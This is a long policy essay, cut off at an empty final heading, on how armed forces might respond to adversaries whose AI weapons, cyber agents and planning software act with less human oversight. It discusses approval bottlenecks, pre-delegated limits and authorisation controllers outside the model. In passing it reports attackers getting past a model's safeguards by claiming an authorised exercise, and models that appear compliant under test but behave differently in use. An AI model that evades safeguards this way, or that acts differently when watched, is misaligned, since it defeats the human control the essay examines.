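# How militaries should prepare for adversary AI agents under weaker human oversight than their own

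## The problem, the terms and the current rules

Armed forces are building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, cyber operations and planning software. They differ in how many of the AI's actions a person must approve first. The United States, Britain and NATO have committed in writing to some form of human judgment or oversight, and many of their officials and defence writers expect to fight opponents who let AI act alone. A force with stricter rules has to decide how to prepare for such an opponent and how much of its own rules to keep.

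Suppose two brigades face each other across a river, each with forty attack drones that can recognise a vehicle from the air. In the first brigade, a person must approve every strike, so each drone radios back a picture and waits. In the second, crews enter a search area and a list of vehicle types, launch the drones, and go back under cover. When both sides start jamming, the first brigade's drones lose their link and turn for home, while the second brigade's drones keep hunting because they work without one. The first brigade does better on a day without jamming, but its six operators still have forty pictures to look at, and a rocket launcher can escape under the trees while its picture waits in the queue. The second brigade's crews cannot call a drone back when an ambulance enters the search area or a ceasefire begins, and they may waste drones on plywood launchers that a person would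 have recognised as fakes.

The brigades are invented, but drones similar to the second brigade's exist. The opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes how a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found no link to a human operator and showed that a commercially available Nvidia chip had steered the drone. On both sides, most strikes in that war still take many people. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the team behind a single small attack drone at three to six people, including a commander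 who decides whether to strike.

### Agents and loops

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing and taking actions itself. Military writers classify such systems by the person's place in the "loop" of machine decisions. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot take an action until a person approves it. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. An operator who has a stop button but only ten seconds to judge forty engagements is therefore effectively out of the loop, even if formally on it. Writers use the term *machine speed* for a pace of action too fast for a person to review each step. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how closely two opposing forces supervise their AI systems.

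The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the Pentagon's terms to these. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, a human-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, and a fully autonomous weapon has a human out of the loop. The terms match only roughly, because the Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon counts as an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A fire-and-forget missile is only semi-autonomous because an operator chooses its target before launch, even though nobody can approve anything afterward.

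So the missing radio link is not enough to classify the Zaporizhzhia drone. If its crew picked out those particular propane tanks, the drone was semi-autonomous by the American definition. If they entered "propane tanks" as a category and left the rest to the software, which is closer to how Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes it, the drone was autonomous. American policy lets an operator choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of targets or a model of tank does not qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for them one at a time under the original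 order.

The same hardware can also fall into different categories depending on its orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the loop. An adversary could move its operators from in the loop to on the loop, perhaps with little more than a new setting and a new order.

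### Weapons, cyber agents and planning software

Adversary systems come in three kinds, of which weapons are the most familiar. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no operator involved. CSIS, however, judges that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy of this sort on a single platform, and that Russia has come closest.

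A cyber agent is software that looks for a way into a network and then works through it step by step, adapting to what it finds. It needs neither an airframe nor a radio link that a defender could jam. Supervising it means approving or halting its steps inside someone else's computers, and a single operation may involve a great many steps.

Planning software merges sensor reports, proposes targets and assigns units to them, but it doesn't fire weapons, and a person may still sign every order. Scale AI, an American contractor, uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for a more ambitious version in which agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news article of June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against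 Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. At that rate, automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, becomes a serious worry. A commander who approves whatever the software proposes is formally in the loop but may add little judgment.

CSIS argues from this that the software that selects targets and directs drones is itself the autonomous weapon system, whatever it is directing, and that the rules should cover it. That would be a large change, because the current American rules concern weapons.

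### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It mainly requires designers to build each weapon so that its commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a human in the loop, although a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which may be a fair account of how American units work. The Congressional Research Service states that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that human judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who sends a drone into a limited area for a limited time, knowing what it will attack there, could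 meet this requirement.

"Appropriate" is deliberately vague. A 2018 US government paper called it a flexible term because the right amount of judgment differs across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This flexibility makes the directive workable for both a missile battery and a drone swarm, but it also means nobody can tell from the text how large an oversight gap the United States has accepted.

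The firmer obligations are procedural. The armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Before fielding the weapon, the services must also show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

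Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering decide with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in that group. A modified weapon goes back through both reviews if its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from what the officials approved. Against an opponent who changes tactics every few weeks, that rule may cause more delay than the requirement for human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and since the defence act for fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon has had to tell Congress when he does.

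Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Nor do supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, provided that they fire at objects and not at people. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, a category that on an ordinary reading includes most planning software. It therefore sets a standard for the American counterpart of only one of the three kinds of adversary system.

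If the first brigade is American, these rules permit it to do more than the scenario allowed. It may defend its headquarters with guns that shoot down incoming drones automatically under a soldier's supervision. It could even field attack drones like the second brigade's if senior officials approved them twice. Just Security found neither a report that the United States has deployed such an offensive weapon nor an official denial. Officials have said that competitors might force the country to develop such weapons.

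Allied policies are no stricter in their wording. An article on The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares several. British policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the wider British framework refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's 2021 principles, revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Australia did not join the 42 states that advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to United Nations experts in September 2025. The article describes Australia's position as permissive in form and aligned with AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. None of these phrases on its own requires a person to approve each attack. Allies that use nearly the same words could still configure their machines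 quite differently, which would matter as soon as they fought together.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It sets out the official American position on the oversight gap, which is that competitors employ AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The memorandum offers no evidence for this claim and names no country there, so whether it is true of China and Russia needs separate examination. The memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to give priority to studying foreign AI, including how other governments govern it, so the White House presumably thinks there is more to learn.

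The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the latest public version still appears to be the one from January 2023. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change. Some of the new policy may stay secret anyway, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

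The White House has hinted at the direction of policy. It wants agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also wants AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. A system with a person on the loop would meet that definition, which does not require approval beforehand.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He feared that weaker safeguards would lead to friendly fire and to the deaths of civilians in countries that host American forces. He also argued that a host government might respond to such an accident by withdrawing bases or overflight rights, which would give an adversary a motive to cause one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded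 too quickly. Gallego put six questions to Hegseth, including whether the department had assessed that danger and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory. He asked for answers by 26 June, but had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

Congress may write some of this into law. The Senate's draft defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define that phrase either. The companies that supply the models also set limits on their use, which the government has resisted. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused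 to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block a system American forces depend on.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rule is awaiting revision, the Pentagon is building the organisation that would work under it. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some of the powers over buying and personnel that normally belong to a service such as the Navy. An interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare the command.

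*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the dates given in a memo of 30 November. The team is to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December 2026 and nominate its first commander by 7 January 2027. It aims for initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin limited work, by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress passes none, the memo's two signatories expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

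The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. The quoted wording covers neither human supervision nor defence against an opponent's autonomous systems. Buying drones in bulk will still force armies to address supervision, because each strike takes three to six people and no army has enough crews to fly all the drones by hand.

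### Five answers

Defence writers and officials have proposed five broad ways to prepare, and a force could adopt several of them together.

- Match the adversary's speed, by letting one's own systems act without human approval wherever waiting for it would lose the fight.
- Set human limits in advance, so that commanders decide beforehand what a machine may attack, where and for how long, and the machine acts only within that pre-delegated authority.
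- Confine automatic response to defence, where machines may stop an incoming missile or a network intruder unaided while people go on approving attacks.
- Deceive and disrupt the adversary's AI through decoys, jamming, false data or attacks on its computers, a group of measures known as counter-AI.
- Seek restraint between rivals, whether by treaty or by confidence-building measures, which are smaller steps such as hotlines and notifications that lower the risk of misreading.

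## The case for matching an adversary's speed

Matching the adversary's speed has support at the top of the Pentagon. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's name. He told commanders that "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes. Imperfect alignment means AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Hegseth was writing about adopting AI in general, and in these passages he does not tell anyone to stop approving strikes.

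In a podcast that SecurityWeek reported on in March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, whereas letting a machine fire by itself would carry little risk because it would only be hitting an incoming missile in space. Michael said the military was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk.

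### Fifty drones in two minutes

Much of the case is arithmetic. In a hypothetical attack, a radar detects fifty drones 5 km from a base, flying straight at it at 150 km/h, so they will arrive in 120 seconds. The base's guns can aim by themselves, but a person must approve each engagement, which takes 8 seconds. That person can approve only 15 engagements before the drones arrive, so the other 35 get through. Approving all fifty one by one would take 400 seconds, so the radar would have to detect the drones almost 17 km away.

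Approving the drones in groups of ten is much faster. If each group also takes 8 seconds, the person finishes in 40 seconds and leaves the guns another 80 to fire. But the person is now judging whole groups, with less than a second for each drone. If some of the base's own drones have lost their radio links and are flying home among the attackers, the person will probably approve shooting them down too.

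The result depends heavily on the assumption of eight seconds per drone. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, so that operators don't approve strikes without thinking. At five seconds each, the person in the example clears 24 drones. At 20 seconds, the time one user of Israel's Lavender targeting system reported spending on each target, the person clears six. The group would exempt time-critical defensive systems, so its proposed minimum might not apply to this base.

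The example also assumes a single approver who starts at once and never tires, and guns that never miss and hit instantly. If the guns must fire before the drones come within a kilometre, the approver has only 96 seconds and clears 12 drones. Without that limit, four approvers could clear all fifty. If the attacker sent five hundred drones, the defender would need 34 approvers, and buying more drones is probably easier than training more approvers. Most importantly, the case for delegation assumes that the machine would sort the drones correctly by itself.

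In the example, as in Michael's, the defender is short of time because the enemy chose when to attack. American rules already let supervised weapons fire automatically at drones attacking a crewed base. To justify the same freedom for attacking weapons, proponents need to show both that machines are faster and that targets escape or radio links fail while a person decides, as happened to the first brigade.

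### How approval becomes a bottleneck

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, predict how people will behave when decisions reach them faster than they can make them. The archive of War Room, the college's online journal, dates the essay 12 September 2024, though one online copy wrongly shows 9 September 2026. The forecast therefore predates the Iran campaign and most of today's AI agents.

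The essay challenges an idea behind American policy that Hill and Gerras call "humans with AI". On this view, people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, so a team of both will beat either alone. Hill and Gerras think this conclusion could be wrong even if people do have such abilities, because the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions in which someone makes it. They expect those conditions to get worse in three steps.

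First, armies have to make more decisions as they collect more data from more sensors and field large numbers of networked autonomous systems. Commanders face more complicated choices, with less time to make them and less control over when they make them.

Then a bottleneck forms, and overloaded people decide badly, late, or not at all. Hill and Gerras think a late decision may be worse than a bad one. Delays also add up. While one approval waits, the information behind the next one gets older, and drones that were supposed to act together act at different times.

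In the third step people improvise. They could ask for help, but their colleagues are overloaded too, and giving up goes against military culture. Some will bundle decisions by approving several machine recommendations as one, like the groups of ten above. Others will defer to the machine and skip required checks. Still others will change its settings without permission. They might mark decisions as less urgent so that someone junior handles them, ask for summaries instead of full reports, or let the software settle more cases alone. Each workaround helps one overloaded person but may cause trouble elsewhere, for example when a summary omits an important fact.

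The essay's title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Two women working at a conveyor belt can't wrap chocolates fast enough, so they eat some and hide others in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and calls for a faster belt. A commander whose operators kept the queue short by improvising might also conclude that they could handle a faster pace.

All of these improvisations give the machine decisions that no commander chose to delegate. This may be the best reason to delegate openly, since a commander who does so can choose which decisions to hand over and test the machine on them first. But apart from remarks by Lavender's users, Hill and Gerras offer no evidence of how often overloaded officers behave this way. A force could also respond to overload by sending each officer fewer decisions.

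In *Beyond Belief*, the last part of the series, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that rivals will delegate anyway. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, their rulers have reason to fear military coups, and both governments fear an American lead. These motives do not show what either country has built. The essay also quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would have let people watch the AI, an arrangement called on-the-loop supervision, but he thought that a force would lose if they tried to intervene.

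Kendall and the two professors treat the value of speed as close to obvious. In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a participant in four war games about future forces complains that the games assumed this value when they should have tested it, though the participant had found the argument persuasive at the time.

### Review that cannot verify

A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, adds that nominal oversight can be worse than none. Reviewers add little safety unless they redo the machine's work, and redoing it cancels most of the benefit of having the machine. If an AI system draws up a target list from intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's movements, no reviewer can read all of that at the pace of the operation. Reviewers can see whether the targets look roughly right but cannot verify the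 reasoning behind them. Under pressure they sign off without really checking, and the review then delays the force without providing the protection that was supposed to justify the delay.

The article compares this to Microsoft's "digital escorts", which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Microsoft had engineers in China maintain government cloud systems. Because Pentagon rules restrict foreign nationals' access to sensitive systems, it hired Americans to enter the engineers' changes for them. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, so they would have struggled to notice sabotage.

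Better AI may not solve the problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people who leave more of the thinking to a system lose first-hand command of the work, and so become less able to catch the system's errors. But a better system makes fewer errors, so it isn't clear whether more would go uncaught.

Whether nominal review is worse than none depends on what the reviewer still catches. The Cipher Brief concedes that reviewers catch some obvious mistakes that AI is bad at recognising, and that their corrections help to improve the system. A machine might propose a hundred targets, five of them wrong, and a hurried reviewer might stop one of the five while ten genuine targets escape during the delay. The commander should keep the reviewer if the mistaken target is an ambulance and the ten that escape are supply trucks, but probably not if the ten are missiles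 on their way to a barracks.

The article proposes that a force either slow or narrow the system until a person can really review its output, or admit that the machine decides and design the controls accordingly. Critics of fast targeting accept much of the same diagnosis. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a Washington hearing where they warned that people may be unable to authenticate targets at the speed of the software. The disagreement is over whether to give up speed or human review.

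The Cipher Brief argues most firmly for speed in cyber operations. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. An article by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes an operation in which AI found flaws, exploited them and collected passwords and other credentials, while people stepped in at only a few points. If a defender's software writes a repair in minutes but staff don't approve it until the next morning, the repair may come too late.

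The Cipher Brief's cyber figures, however, measure how fast attacks arrive, not whether anyone supervised them. They also mainly support delegating repairs, which an administrator can usually undo. The Cipher Brief itself calls for separate rules for reversible and irreversible actions, so its figures do little to justify strikes that no person has approved.

### Control after launch

Wood (2026) argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that a force that delegates openly can still keep control of its weapons. He defends the use of weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch, arguing that people can control them beforehand.

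Wood mainly objects to the demand for "meaningful human control" over each attack, which he attributes to the campaign groups Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. He calls this demand a ban in disguise. He argues that it would rule out anti-missile systems that must fire without waiting for human approval and, if applied consistently, would also rule out mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles.

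Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He argues that control depends on the policy loop. His example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night when farmers have gone home. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before it fires, and give it a list of markings it must never attack. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says, the commander was in control and took a risk, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building the enemy is shooting from.

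Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set a higher standard. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and that autonomous weapons can't do this. Wood replies with the example of his office thermostat. It heats the room as he set it to, but it can't account for a visiting colleague whose medical condition requires a warmer room. If Wood forgets to change the setting, he has failed in his duty, but he still controlled the thermostat. He argues that the law of war likewise does not require a weapon to understand reasons.

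Wood then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it. A weapon extends the will of a commander who has decided what it should destroy and understands it well enough to foresee the results. Planning software can have the opposite effect, because its recommendation comes first and shapes what the officer thinks afterward. The second brigade's drone crews chose the search area and the vehicle types themselves, so on this view they may have more control than an officer who signs each line of a computer-generated target list.

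This is a strong reply to anyone who equates control with a human's final click, but its scope is limited. Wood assumes that the people using the weapons act in good faith. He excludes weapons that learn in the field, and he says he is not making a positive case for autonomous weapons. But Hill and Gerras expect rivals to field AI that adapts swiftly to changes on the battlefield. A force that matched such AI would use machines whose behaviour is harder to foresee, and Wood's idea of control requires foresight. Wood notes that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight, but a drone that searches for an hour leaves far more time for an ambulance to arrive or a ceasefire to begin. He accepts that longer gaps between launch and impact call for more precautions.

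### Accountability and political control

Critics doubt that anyone would answer for an unsupervised machine's mistakes. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace institute, asks in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* who is accountable when a system makes a mistake, escalates a conflict or acts unpredictably. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, grades systems by autonomy and lists the dangers of each grade. When a machine selects and acts within a defined mission, one danger is that responsibility spreads across everyone who designed and authorised it. At the highest grade, the dangers include gaps in attribution and uncertainty about who is in command.

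Michael Horowitz, a scholar and former defense official, replies in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law already require human responsibility for the use of force with any weapon, from a bow and arrow to an autonomous system. The Cipher Brief would place more of that responsibility on developers, testers, commanders and the policymakers who approved the system. That seems fairer than blaming an operator who had no time to check anything. But even with a legal duty in place, investigators may be unable to establish what any one person knew, and each of these people could blame the others. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that there are no mature frameworks yet for holding AI suppliers to account.

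Political control is harder to restore afterward, because a machine can win an engagement that its government would have chosen to avoid. Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the same college as Hill and Gerras, warn in War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. They draw on many war games. In a short story in Military Strategy Magazine, an AI system gives a NATO officer 60 seconds to authorise an attack. The system has been right all week, but she suspects that the enemy wants to bait NATO into firing first. She is already working to the machine's deadline, but taking her out of the decision would remove the only person who suspects a trap.

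Proponents answer that militaries need not delegate every decision. Michael's levels of autonomy and The Cipher Brief's separate rules for irreversible acts would both leave people in charge of the gravest choices. But a small act, such as shooting down one aircraft, can have grave consequences. Hill and Gerras also want arms control alongside the new systems, but they think the United States must have such weapons before it can lead the negotiations. Project Ploughshares rejects the premise that such systems are inevitable and thinks governments can still choose to limit them.

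### Errors at scale

When a tired gunner makes a mistake, the gunner at the next post may not repeat it. If a thousand drones run the same software, they may all misread the same kind of vehicle at the same time, and an enemy who discovers the flaw can exploit it everywhere. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which studied AI agents in a biology laboratory, found a similar danger on a small scale. Agents act fast and across many systems at once, so a minor mistake can spread before anyone notices.

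Hill and Gerras use a related idea for the opposite purpose. They cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts are prone to failures that start small and spread. In their account, the people who bundle decisions and alter settings make such accidents more likely. But tight links also spread a machine's errors, and removing the people does not loosen those links.

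The proponents' main answer is testing. Hill and Gerras would make military AI compete with human experts in simulations of complex, uncertain battles and require it to be "better than the best". The Cipher Brief acknowledges that such evidence does not exist for most autonomous systems now in use or under consideration. Project Ploughshares doubts that tests would be conclusive, because AI models can appear compliant during testing and behave differently in use.

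Pentagon policy may not produce that evidence soon. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises Hegseth's memo for measuring success by how fast the forces adopt new technology rather than how reliably it works. Hill and Gerras also want the United States to move quickly, but they would require a system to outperform human experts before trusting it with lethal decisions.

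## The case for setting human limits in advance

Supporters of pre-delegated authority accept much of the case for speed, including the point that nobody can review every action of a fast machine. But they think people keep their authority if they set the machine's limits before it acts and engineers build those limits into the system.

Armies already treat human subordinates in a similar way. NATO calls this mission command and defines it by "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", as quoted in *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*. A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge will fill in much that the orders leave out. Software may not, so its orders have to be much more explicit.

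Others besides Wood place human control before launch. Roorda (2015) had already made a similar argument about the law of war in *NATO's Targeting Process*, and Sari (2026) describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. On this view, even an autonomous weapon does not select its targets entirely by itself, because people have already ruled out most possible targets.

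### Orders that software can follow

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and his co-author Flanagan present the best-known version of the proposal in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026). They expect the side that waits for human approval to lose. They point to Ukraine, where operators routinely launch drones knowing that jamming will cut the link within minutes. Success then depends on how well the operators programmed the software that takes over.

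Commanders would therefore have to state their intent precisely enough for a machine to follow. They would specify the targets, area, time limit, prohibited acts and conditions for aborting, as well as what the machine should do if it loses contact or meets something they didn't anticipate. After launch they would watch the machines, and redirect or recall them whenever communications allowed. Petraeus and Flanagan would keep some judgments with people throughout, including when to escalate and whether a strike serves its political purpose.

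In their example, a commander lets autonomous systems strike enemy armoured vehicles moving within a defined corridor, but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Suppose the corridor is 10 km long and 2 km wide and contains one school. The circle around the school covers about 0.8 of the 20 square kilometres, so the systems can strike without confirmation in 96% of the corridor, and the officer reviews only targets near the school, where a mistake would be worst. A tank driving straight across the circle at 30 km/h spends two minutes inside, which is long enough for the officer to look at a picture and answer.

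In a town the rule is much more restrictive. Ten schools and clinics whose circles don't overlap would put almost 40% of the corridor under human confirmation. The commander also has to allow for bad navigation. If jamming can shift a drone's estimate of a tank's position by 300 metres, a tank that seems to be 600 metres from the school may be only 300 metres away. Keeping the true distance above 500 metres then requires an 800-metre circle, which covers more than two and a half times the area. If the permission covers only "moving" tanks, one that stops to refuel is off limits. The programmer has to ask whether the commander meant that, which a human crew would already know.

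Commanders can also vary the task. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes tasks ranging from reconnaissance in a defined area to finding and destroying targets there. The latter is meant for intense fighting where no civilians are present.

Militaries were setting human limits in advance before modern AI. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a Tomahawk missile that the Navy developed in the 1980s to fire toward ships beyond the horizon. When the missile reached the target area, it switched on its radar and searched for a target by itself. The Navy never used it against an enemy. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army fired artillery shells whose submunitions each scanned an area about 150 metres across for vehicles to attack, and they destroyed nearly 50 vehicles.

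The corridor in the example is more than a thousand times larger than that area, and the Pentagon has worried about the size of a search area before. In the 1990s the Air Force and the Army worked on a small munition that could search for its own targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, said Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or mission time grew.

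### Permission outside the model

Written limits are of little use if the software can exceed them. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argued in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that American policy requires human judgment, but nothing in a weapon's wiring guarantees that anyone exercises it before the machine acts. If the machine acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for a decision he never made. Restraints inside the AI model may fail too. The attackers in the largely automated cyber operation described earlier got past the model's safeguards by telling it that it was running an authorised defensive exercise.

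Oktenli proposes three design properties. A mechanism outside the AI model should decide whether an action is authorised, preferably using hardware the model does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system should pause for a limited time and abort if authorisation has not arrived. The system's freedom to act alone should depend on the stakes, so that it may move or gather more data but needs a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings.

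For example, the model on a drone over the corridor might propose attacking an armoured vehicle 420 metres from the school. The model cannot release the weapon itself, so it sends the proposal to a separate controller, which holds the commander's limits and its own map. The controller finds that the type of target, the area and the time all fall within the order, but that the vehicle is too close to the school for the drone to attack without an officer's approval. It sends an officer a picture and gives her 60 seconds to answer. If she approves, the drone attacks. If she refuses, or if jamming blocks her answer until the time runs out, the drone drops the attack but may keep following the vehicle.

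By then the vehicle may have driven 500 metres and left the circle. In a second Modern War Institute article, from August 2026, Oktenli argues that a permission should lapse if the data behind it change before the weapon fires. Under that rule, the model would have to submit a new proposal.

Such a controller can check time and position fairly well, but checking what the target is will be much harder. If the model mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier and the controller cannot identify vehicles independently, the controller will apply the rules for armoured carriers to the bus.

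Cyber agents present a different difficulty because, as Oktenli himself warns, a machine can cause serious harm through steps that each look innocent. Judging an action by what it touches still checks only one action at a time. It might stop an agent from shutting down a hospital's computers, but not from taking the many small steps that led there. *The Army Is Connecting Its Apps. Who Authorizes Their Actions?* (Oktenli, 2026) addresses a similar question about planning software that can act through other programs. Oktenli offers the three properties as requirements for future systems and reports no trial of a weapon that has them.

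### Five seconds to decide

Oktenli does not say how long the pause should last. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to set a minimum of five seconds. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of an intelligence officer aboard a destroyer in the South China Sea. An AI system reports, with 94% confidence, that a fast attack craft is closing on the carrier group, and it lets her authorise an attack instantly. She has time to read the confidence figure, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6% or whether the radio signal in the report really came from that vessel. She approves the attack, and the system logs her approval.

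Five seconds would let her at least look at the evidence. At 40 knots the craft would come about 100 metres closer, so a delay for a single craft would probably do little harm. If there were thirty, spending five seconds on each in turn would take two and a half minutes, and the last craft would be 3 km closer. If all thirty delays ran at once, the ship could satisfy the rule in five seconds, but she would have only a sixth of a second for each craft. The proposal requires a delay between a recommendation and an attack, but it can't ensure that anyone spends that time on the target in question.

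The five-second minimum rests largely on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. The group's article puts five seconds in the middle of the workable range, while the Americans for Responsible Innovation report of April 2026 puts it at the lower bound. A driver has one road to look at and no enemy trying to deceive him, so treating five seconds as the lower bound seems safer. The group also cites a 2003 accident in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds, which was not enough, but the group admits that the accident does not show that a five-second minimum would have helped.

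Americans for Responsible Innovation also acknowledges that if China or Russia fields systems that engage at machine speed, the minimum will put American forces at a disadvantage, and they will no longer have a comparable decision cycle. It replies that American systems already operate with delays in their data, and that even fast air defences such as the Navy's Aegis give their supervisors a few seconds. Operational commanders could also waive the minimum if they notified Congress. But against an opponent with faster weapons, commanders would have a reason to waive it in almost every battle, so it might apply mainly in the fights where it mattered least.

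The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that at the March 2026 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States declined to accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations.

### Moving authority upstream

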